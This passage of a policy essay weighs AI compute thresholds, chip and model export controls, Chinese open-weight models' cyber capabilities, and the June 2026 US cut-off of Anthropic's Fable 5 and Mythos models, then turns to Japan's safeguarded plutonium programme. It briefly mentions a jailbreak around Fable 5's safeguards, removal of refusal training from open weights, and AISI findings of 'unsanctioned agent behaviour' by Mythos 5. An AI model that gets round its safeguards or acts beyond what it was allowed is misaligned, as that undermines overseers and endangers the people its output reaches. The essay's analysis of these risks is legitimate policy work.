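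The next open model, Kimi K3, did not repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model, which Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released in July. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let it run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so on 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did get further than GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

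Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3, looked much closer. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 percent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI measured the same model in October and put its lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, so Z.ai's own results, like DeepSeek's, made its model look stronger than outside testing did.

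The test results don't support the claim in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) that open models have advanced so far that restricting the strongest closed ones no longer matters. A lag of about six months in cyber skills gives software makers time to find and repair flaws before attackers can use an equally strong model with its safeguards removed, which AISI calls a "preparation time". But that lag is short by the standards of international politics. EuroHPC JU allows three times as long to build a single gigafactory.

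Estimates from the autumn differ on whether the American lead over China is shrinking or growing. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3 percent behind the best American one on the LiveBench test, down from 15 percent early in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A score gap does not show how many months behind the Chinese models are, and only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a score of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index, and a possible lag of nine months. The index had changed its method in the meantime, which accounts for part of the difference.

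All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's release. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic test finished models for months before releasing them, while Z.ai probably releases within days. If so, the lag behind the American companies' internal models is longer than any of these estimates.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

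Published estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency are about 3 times, about 6 times, and 16 to 60 times. They may differ partly because they measure different things, since a leader making a new advance and a follower repeating an old one can save very different amounts of compute.

Epoch AI's table of models shows how much compute followers can save. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 142.0 on the ECI. Three months later DeepSeek released a version of its R1 model that scores 142.2 and took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth as much. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, on about an eleventh of the compute, though Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. These pairs don't give a yearly rate, since the first developer may have used more compute than it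 needed. But they suggest that the compute a follower needs to reach a given score falls by more than 3 times a year.

Suppose that in December 2026 a model needs 10^26 FLOP of training before it can give real help with a biological weapon, and that an agreement sets its threshold at that level. The table shows how much compute the same capability takes in later years at two of the rates, and how many H100s could supply it in a year, assuming the same 40 percent efficiency as the breakout estimates.

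| Date | FLOP needed, 3 times a year | H100s for a one-year run | FLOP needed, 16 times a year | H100s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10^26 | 7,900 | 10^26 | 7,900 |
| December 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2,600 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 500 |
| December 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 880 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 31 |
| December 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 290 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 2 |

At the lower rate, a cluster the size of the one that trained A.X K1 could produce the dangerous model in a year-long run from about mid-2028. At the higher rate, it could do so from the summer of 2027, and by the end of 2028 a few dozen chips would be enough, so inspectors could not find the run by looking for large data centres. Nobody knows whether gains of 16 times a year could continue for three years, and a rate averaged over general benchmarks may not hold for one dangerous skill. Even at the lower rate, the threshold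 would be nine times too high after two years.

Regulators can lower the threshold. Most of the treaty proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) allow for this. One would have member states meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and two researchers on compute thresholds suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. At a gain of 16 times a year, a threshold reviewed annually would be 16 times too high just before each review, and one reviewed every two months about 1.6 times too high.

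The proposals also start with lower thresholds than current law, at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, so they would apply to far more projects. A.X K1 would exceed 10^24, and even Singapore's small SEA-LION model would exceed 10^21. If the threshold keeps pace with the technology, it will cover the modest national projects that a regime with a high threshold could safely ignore.

### Capability that a threshold does not count

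Training efficiency is only part of the problem, because a model can also gain ability in ways that a count of training compute misses.

Further training of an existing model is the clearest case. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text, which usually takes most of the compute, and then train it further for particular tasks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the pretraining. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the further training. According to Interconnects, GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks although it has about a third as many weights. A rule that counted only pretraining compute would have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 as the same model. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether to count further training at all. Counting it would help with Z.ai, which said it had used more compute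 at that stage, but not with a small team that uses little compute to adapt a downloaded model or remove its refusals. AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

Distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else used and that the threshold doesn't count towards the new model. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The claim serves the committee's interest in tougher policy and Anthropic's in weaker competitors,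 and Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains. In Interconnects' view, distillation is not the main factor, because copying answers does not give a developer the training environments and infrastructure that Z.ai used. The best evidence that it matters is an unnamed source's statement to Reuters that better American safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5.

Users can also use more compute after training by letting a model work longer on a problem or try it many times. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate reliably, and the simulation had no defenders who might notice the failures. But repeated attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its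 attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. However, more compute does not always help. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps, then stalled with tokens left.

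A developer can also spread one training run over several sites, so that no single building looks large enough to matter. A site with 8,000 H100s would need about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, but four such sites together would need 90 days. Even if slow connections between them halved their speed, they would finish in six months. Inspectors would have to know who the customers are and add up chips by owner or customer instead of by building, as the November BIS rule already does for sites that share a network.

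Epoch AI's estimates show the combined effect of more efficient training and these other gains. Eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026, seven of them Chinese and one from OpenAI, each took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Over those eight months, the best ECI score among them rose from 142 to 148, higher than that of Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model of August 2025. The EU's 10^25 threshold would have missed all eight if it relied on compute alone.

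### Where chip controls still bind

Compute must matter more than that suggests, since Chinese developers evidently mind losing it. Moonshot rents most of its computing power abroad, and a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that its usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all overseas access. The source said that Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall and that Moonshot's next flagship might slip to the middle of 2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but that could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. These predictions come from unnamed insiders, and Moonshot's worst case assumes a complete cut-off.

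A longer interval between releases increases the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. The newest available model is on average half an interval old, so going from six months to twelve adds about three months to the average lag. Just before the next release, users would be another six months behind. That is a substantial gain for a safety regime, about half the lag that Epoch AI measured in cyber skills.

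BIS has left some access open. Its guidance of 1 December gives some operators already serving Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and BIS will review requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects the effect to vary among developers. Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, while others already train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on rented compute would mainly hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship models, and that defences against distillation would affect smaller updates sooner.

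Huawei's chips are China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, against 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 on dense workloads, and has half the R200's memory. China can compensate by using more chips if it can make enough of them, but Triolo says its industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

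It is harder to establish how much of the lag comes from denial. *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes on AI risk, says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute but leads by only about six and a half months. CSET's shares of world compute imply a ratio of 5 to 1, so the 16 is uncertain. If followers' training efficiency improved threefold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute would need two and a half years to catch up. If it improved sixtyfold a year, the developer would need eight months, much closer to the measured lag. The comparison is crude, because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers rather than to train models. Still, it suggests that a large advantage in chips produces a lead of months rather than years, and that the lag would be shorter without the controls, though not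 by how much.

Customers' spending shows that those months are valuable. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Many buyers pay for the best model even though it costs far more. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, some of the American companies' revenue reflects better products and sales teams, and free downloads earn their developers nothing. The House committee also found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and close enough to the frontier.

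### What denial is worth in four futures

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), sorts possible futures by how fast the frontier moves and by the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. The article advises governments outside the United States and China, but the same two variables determine how long denial delays followers. If followers advance at the leaders' pace, the delay is the gap divided by that pace.

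Of the four scenarios, Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. Judging by the names of the other three, Tiered Access has slow progress and a large gap, Transform or Die has fast progress and a small gap, and Adopt for Advantage has slow progress and a small gap. In the table's illustrative numbers, slow progress is 1 ECI point a month, about OpenAI's pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and fast progress is 3 points a month. A small gap is 6 points, and a large gap is 18, about the distance from GPT-4o to o3.

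| Scenario | Speed (points a month) | Gap (points) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | 3 | 18 | 6 months |
| Tiered Access | 1 | 18 | 18 months |
| Transform or Die | 3 | 6 | 2 months |
| Adopt for Advantage | 1 | 6 | 6 months |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, and developers learn to block distillation and protect their methods. Denial is worth most here because it withholds the most dangerous capabilities and no close substitute exists. Six months is also too low an estimate of the delay in this case, because Carnegie expects the gap between American and Chinese systems to grow rapidly. The US government would have the power and the incentive to restrict access. Carnegie sees early signs of this in June 2026, when Washington revoked foreign access to Mythos and Fable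 and stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, before lifting both restrictions.

Tiered Access gives the longest delay in the table, at eighteen months. That would be enough time to repair a great deal of software and perhaps to set up inspections, and the frontier would not have moved far in the meantime. But slow progress also makes denial less urgent, because if a government did receive the best model, others would have time to study the dangers of the advantage it gained.

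Denial is least effective in Transform or Die, where new capabilities arrive quickly and everyone has them about two months later, leaving hardly any time to prepare. A state that cannot download a new capability this month can download it next quarter, so the only defence that works is one that assumes attackers will have it too. Cyber capability will follow this pattern if open models start to repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

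Adopt for Advantage argues that denial delays a country by six months but withholds little, because cheap models are almost as good as the best ones. A government can get most of what it wants from AI, such as better hospitals or public services, from a model it already has. Refusing it chips would slow those uses without keeping any important dangerous capability out of its reach.

Carnegie cautions that its variables are not independent and that the world may move between scenarios. Denial itself can cause such a move, because chip controls and defences against distillation widen the gap, which makes further denial more effective. Good Huawei chips, or a decision by Washington to sell more Nvidia chips to China, would narrow it again. States that download their models may depend instead on what Chinese developers choose to release. Alibaba has kept its newest large model, Qwen 4, closed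 and sells access to it. If other Chinese developers did the same, the open-weight lag would grow without any change in American policy, but a government cut off by Washington could still buy access from China.

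## What denial costs in legitimacy and cooperation

A few months' delay is not worth it if the government that was refused then stops helping to enforce the rules. An agreement on compute would need that help, because the states that host data centres would have to register chips, find out who rents them and report any that go missing. Most of those states neither design the chips nor train the leading models.

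The argument against denial is that when governments that already have a technology write the rules limiting it, others suspect them of protecting their lead. The suspicious governments then comply less, share less information and pay for their own models. The agreement then loses the reports, inspections and, eventually, scarcity of compute that it depends on. Each step in this argument could be true without leading to the next. For example, a government can resent a rule and still obey it, or build a cluster for reasons unrelated to resentment.

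### The right to rule and the belief in it

The claim that denial drives governments away is about whether they believe an institution is legitimate, because governments act on what they believe. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006), which discusses bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, separates this belief from legitimacy itself. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, which includes issuing rules and attaching penalties to breaking them or benefits to keeping them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has that right. People could reject the authority of a scrupulously fair inspectorate or accept that of a biased one for years.

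Cooperation needs the belief that an institution is legitimate, because agreeing that some institution should exist is not enough. All states might want a body to regulate AI and still prefer different ones, since every design favours some states over others. Buchanan and Keohane contrast this with the rule about which side of the road to drive on, where hardly anyone minds which side is chosen. Self-interest or fear can also make a state comply, but interests change and threats lose credibility. Support based on moral reasons may survive such changes.

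They also say that when a state accepts an institution's authority, it acquires a "content-independent" reason to comply, one that does not depend on liking the particular rule, as a club member has after agreeing to the club's rules. A compute regime would rely heavily on such reasons, because a government told to shrink its cluster will seldom agree that the cluster was too big.

Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as the test of an international institution's right to rule, because many governments abuse their own citizens and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. A weak state's consent may also mean little if staying out would ruin its trade. They presume that a legitimate institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but they don't consider that consent sufficient, partly because democratic governments tend to neglect the interests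 of foreigners. They also don't require the institution to be fully just, since states disagree about what justice requires and the institution has to work in the meantime.

By this standard, an AI agreement would not lose its right to rule just because a state objected to being refused a cluster. An agreement that a few rich democracies wrote for their own voters would have a weaker claim to that right. Buchanan and Keohane add that powerful states generally pose a greater threat to weak ones when they act outside institutions than when they dominate institutions from within. If so, a refusal by a common body should cause less resentment than the same refusal by one government acting alone. The best recent example is a refusal by a single government.

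### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and said it was too good at finding security flaws for general release. Vetted partners could use it through Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with added classifiers that intercept dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model.

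On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics, but the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

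Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US order blocking foreign access was, by several accounts, the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

The largest group to lose access was the public, which had been using Fable 5 for three days. Mythos 5 had far fewer users. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* gives about 50 organisations in the trusted-access programme, while TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* gives roughly 200 Glasswing partners, a figure that may include users of the April model. Mythos users included security bodies. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI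 Safety Playbook* that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, but he does not name them. The order also covered British staff at AISI, which had spent the weeks before the launch helping to attack Fable's safeguards.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, that even parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) had lost access to the model. A separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon may have contributed to the loss.

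Access came back in stages, starting in the US. By 27 June Washington had let Anthropic supply some "trusted" US firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 30 June that his department had lifted the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored service the next day. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* lists Anthropic's offers to the US government, including early access to new models for testing and fast warnings about serious jailbreaks.

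By mid-July, Washington had allowed some allies limited access to Mythos, according to an article in The Register that SoylentNews (2026) reposted. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only vetted American organisations received it at first, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Russian by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as fast as possible.

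### Did the order look like self-interest?

European officials considered the order unfair to allies. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, as News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reported in German. Both objected to the restrictions applying to Europe, but neither disputed Washington's authority to control exports.

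Three days after the order, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Downing Street had lobbied the White House for an exemption. British officials voiced suspicion of American motives later, in September, when Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing. They spoke of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned about depending on a handful of AI tools. The reports that quote British, European, Canadian and Korean officials quote no Japanese ones, so Japan's reaction cannot be used as evidence for either side.

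American conduct gave these officials grounds for suspicion. Lutnick said the review had served to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Hendrix notes that a week before the order, the administration had told its own security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American personnel depend. The administration then made Anthropic disable a system on which allied governments depended.

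A domestic dispute with Anthropic, as well as a wish to protect a national lead, may also have motivated the June order. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found that those measures looked designed to punish Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was a legal attack on one company or extreme hawkishness (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The NSA's loss of access fits a domestic dispute better than it fits a plan to keep foreigners behind.

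A domestic quarrel would hardly reassure allies. If a dispute between an American president and an American company can cut off a government's security tools, good relations with Washington are not enough to protect its access. The claim that unilateral denial looks self-serving therefore holds up fairly well in the June case, though denial can also look arbitrary.

### Compliance and information

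There was no AI agreement to break in June, so the case can't show whether resentment reduces compliance with one. It does provide evidence about information sharing, where the allies did almost the opposite of what the argument predicts. AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which came out in July, after the cut-off. In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about frontier AI and cyberattacks. By late July, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative for protecting sensitive technology (Kurosaki 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*). They include Britain, Japan and Australia.

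Dependence probably explains this better than trust does, because a government asking for an exemption has a strong incentive to cooperate. In Buchanan and Keohane's terms, this is cooperation from self-interest, and it would weaken if these governments found another supplier.

Where information sharing did stop, the supplier ended it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time the institute had not tested one of the company's models before release. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the same month. Some officials in London suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but nobody has confirmed this. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might lose access to new models from both companies.

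That loss directly weakens safety. AISI had earlier published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, and a safety regime needs such findings from someone other than the developer. Denying a model to a competent foreign tester removes a check on the model, even if the tester's government does not resent the denial.

The allies are also an easy test, and chip controls depend more on countries that host large data centres, such as Malaysia. Suppose a shipment of diverted chips passes through five countries, and each government has an independent 20 percent chance (an invented figure) of noticing and reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. If two governments stop reporting, it falls to 49 percent. The chance that diversion is reported can therefore fall substantially without any government formally leaving the regime.

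Washington can force some of this cooperation. The customer checks in the November rule require operators who want American chips to answer questions, whatever they think of the rules. This pressure works as long as the chips have no good substitute. If Huawei or another supplier starts making comparable chips, a regime built on this pressure would need voluntary help that it had not cultivated.

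### National programmes

South Korea is the best evidence for the claim that denying governments access makes them build their own models. On 16 July its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a cybersecurity model by the end of the year, and *Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year* (The Korea Times, 2026) linked the promise to worries about the American controls. Bae admitted that Korea's existing sovereign AI could not cope with the newest threats, and he repeated a call to consider developing a model as capable as Mythos in the long run. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, wrote that fears over access had "accelerated" the government's push.

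Six weeks later Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the presidential AI council, warned that controls on frontier models could return at any time. But Ha also wanted a review of whether the national model project still served its purpose and could narrow the gap with the frontier (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The review could lead to a larger programme or a different one.

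The Korean programme predates the cut-off. The government launched a contest in 2025 to pick national AI champions and support them with GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*. By June 2026 four companies remained, with two winners due by early 2027. The cut-off seems to have given one model a new purpose and perhaps an earlier completion date. Bae's plan was only to train the existing model further on security data, so meeting the ministry's deadline does not require a new cluster large enough to cross a compute threshold. A Mythos-class model might require one, but in July such a model was only under consideration and had no reported budget.

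British and European responses contain less that is new. According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported in August that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models. The assessment is a change in conduct, though it is only a study. In the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered questions about dependence by talking of "building strength over key parts of the value chain", an aim closer to bargaining power than to self-sufficiency. British MPs had raised the same issue in April.

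The European Union proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act before the order could have influenced it. The act, meant to stop foreign states from deciding whether Europe has access to important AI, appeared earlier in June, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026). The EU's gigafactory tender opened after the order, but the Commission had announced the plan in February 2025.

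European researchers disagreed about whether Europe should build its own AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and run capable models of its own, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich, who wants joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. A contract alone would not have helped in June, because an American company has to obey an export order whatever it has promised a customer, so the trade threats are the part of his proposal that matters.

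Governments wanted sovereign AI long before June, so the June order did not start the movement. By January 2026 the CNAS index already listed nearly 130 initiatives in more than 50 countries, according to Kurosaki. Denial may still have been a cause, because the chip controls and the AI Diffusion Rule came earlier. The June case can show only whether one more refusal, this time of models, added to demand that earlier refusals may have helped create.

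Many of the demands would also remain after any concession. Bae told the July briefing that he wanted Korea to climb from third to second place in an international ranking of AI competitiveness, and access to an American model would not achieve that. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) treats sovereign AI largely as industrial policy. Belli recommends public money for research laboratories, specialised models, national datasets and computing for strategic sectors. He also recommends using enough different suppliers that none can use a country's dependence to apply political pressure. He thinks few states can build frontier AI and advises the rest not to copy the leaders.

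This objection matters less for a safety regime than it seems to, because the demands that assured access would not satisfy mostly need only modest clusters. The wish for a Mythos-class model is the demand that would push a state towards a frontier training run, and it comes more directly from the fear of losing access to Mythos. A credible promise of access might therefore remove the part of sovereign AI programmes that threatens a compute threshold, even if most of the programmes continued.

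### Does a quick restoration undo the damage?

The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which is short compared with the years it takes to build a data centre or draft a law. A finance ministry would be rash to fund a national frontier model because of such a short interruption. This is a strong objection to the idea that the June interruption alone caused large programmes.

It is weaker as a point about belief. The order showed that Washington could remove a model from every foreign user within hours, and lifting it did not take that power away. Ha's warning came two months after service had returned. Other governments also gained no say in the next decision, because Anthropic negotiated the lifting with American officials, and the commitments that followed were to the US government. In September, British officials were worried about losing access again.

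### When refusal is justified

A capability may be dangerous enough to justify withholding it even if that causes resentment. The US government's strongest argument rests on a claim that no agency has confirmed. According to TechSpot, Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. If that is true, and if officials believed that a jailbreak could give the public the same ability, stopping access while they investigated was a reasonable precaution. Anthropic found that the jailbreak was narrow, but it was losing customers and so had a commercial interest in that finding. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, reviewed the research and agreed with it.

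European displeasure would not make such a precaution wrong. Buchanan and Keohane's account allows a rule that some states dislike, provided that the institution making it has the right to rule. But the danger is a reason to restrict the capability and gives little reason to restrict users by nationality, since an American could have used the same jailbreak. American police can reach Americans more easily than foreigners abroad, but that does not fully justify the order, which also covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

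The US government could have denied access with less damage to its legitimacy and to allied cooperation. It could have published the level of capability that triggers a suspension, shown its evidence to allied testers, set an end date and heard appeals. AISI already knew Fable's safeguards and could have assessed the jailbreak. After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a common scale for jailbreaks, which rates how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily it could be weaponized and how easily others could discover the jailbreak. A government could suspend any model with a jailbreak above a stated score, for everyone. Allies would still dislike losing the model, but they would have a reason to accept the decision that did not depend on trusting whoever was president.

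### What would show that denial caused new programmes

The simplest test is to count new projects after June and compare them with a baseline. The CNAS index grew from nearly 130 initiatives in January to 185 in its data to June, or about 11 a month. At that pace it would reach about 250 by the end of December even if the cut-off had no effect, so only a total well above that would suggest an effect. The index also grows when its researchers find older projects, so the dates of announcements matter more than the total.

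Comparing countries would give better evidence, but the order applied to every foreigner at once, so no group was unaffected. Countries were still affected to different degrees, because some governments used Mythos on critical systems and others did not, and Washington later restored access to some allies before others. If denial drives national AI programmes, governments still waiting for Mythos should commit more new money to them than similar governments that have regained access. The comparison would be imperfect because Washington chooses who regains access, and the governments it trusts most may have wanted national models least.

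Officials' explanations are weaker evidence than they seem. The cut-off gives a useful argument to anyone who already wanted a national model and to companies that hope to build one. Sung Kim, who said that the order underlined the importance of Korea's programme, runs Upstage, one of the four companies still competing for state support. Internal papers that compare options before a minister has chosen one would be stronger evidence. The British Cabinet Office's assessment may be such a paper, but the government has not published it.

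Budgets would be even stronger evidence. A government moved by the cut-off should spend money it had not planned to spend on protecting itself from another one, for example on its own chips or a model it can run without American permission. The most persuasive evidence would be a government that received a firm guarantee of access and then cancelled or shrank a frontier project it had justified by the lack of one. No government has had such a guarantee for AI, but the history of nuclear fuel supply offers cases to compare. South Korea's choice of two winners, due by early 2027, will be an early test of whether budgets change, because the support they receive can be compared with what the government promised when it opened the contest in 2025.

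## Japan's safeguarded fuel cycle

Japan is the only state without nuclear weapons that has built a commercial-scale plant to separate plutonium. The United States, which had supplied much of the fuel, first objected and then consented. Japan is therefore the longest-running example of verified national capability.

### The Tokai dispute

Japan imports most of its energy, so its planners wanted to recover plutonium from spent reactor fuel and reuse it. In the 1970s a state corporation built a French-designed reprocessing plant at Tokai. The United States had enriched the uranium in the spent fuel, and a 1968 agreement let Japan reprocess such fuel only if both governments judged that safeguards would be effective.

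American policy changed just as the plant was ready to start. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, hoping other countries would do the same. Approving Tokai would have made it harder to persuade them.

The Japanese government saw this as unequal treatment. A year earlier, Japan had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. West Germany, another treaty member without nuclear weapons, had run a small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe since 1971, and the United States had no comparable veto over reprocessing in the European Community. American negotiators wanted Japan to alter Tokai so that it would never produce pure plutonium. Japan replied that the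 changes would be expensive and would leave a finished plant idle for years.

In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years. In return, Japan postponed a plant for turning the plutonium into pure oxide, agreed to study ways of keeping it mixed with uranium, and let the IAEA and foreign experts test new safeguards at Tokai. Spent fuel of this kind is a little under 1 percent plutonium, so 99 tonnes contained roughly 800 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg, which it calls a significant quantity, as enough for one bomb.

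The United States renewed its consent several times over the next decade. It could refuse each time if the inspections were failing, which gave it more control than a single decision would have. Japan later began keeping the plutonium mixed with uranium, but this achieved less. Ordinary chemistry can separate the two metals, so the IAEA's planning estimate for turning the mixed powder into bomb parts is one to three weeks, the same as for pure plutonium oxide.

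### Consent in advance

A cooperation agreement that took effect in July 1988 ended the short renewals. The United States consented for thirty years to reprocessing at listed Japanese plants and to sending spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing. Japan could add new plants to the list once it had agreed safeguards for them with the IAEA. The United States kept the right to suspend its consent if the risk of proliferation or the threat to its security increased significantly, and to demand its material back if Japan broke the agreement. South Korea has long asked for equal treatment.

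Advance consent gave Japanese utilities the certainty they needed to plan a much larger plant. It also reduced American influence, because suspending consent partway through a thirty-year programme would have caused a diplomatic crisis, whereas refusing a renewal would have been a routine decision.

The agreement's initial thirty-year term ended in July 2018. Neither government had given notice to end it, so it continued automatically, and either can now terminate it on six months' notice. In the same month the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body, adopted a policy of reducing the plutonium stock. The United States has since had more legal power over the programme than it did between 1988 and 2018, though using that power would mean confronting an ally.

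### How inspectors follow the plutonium

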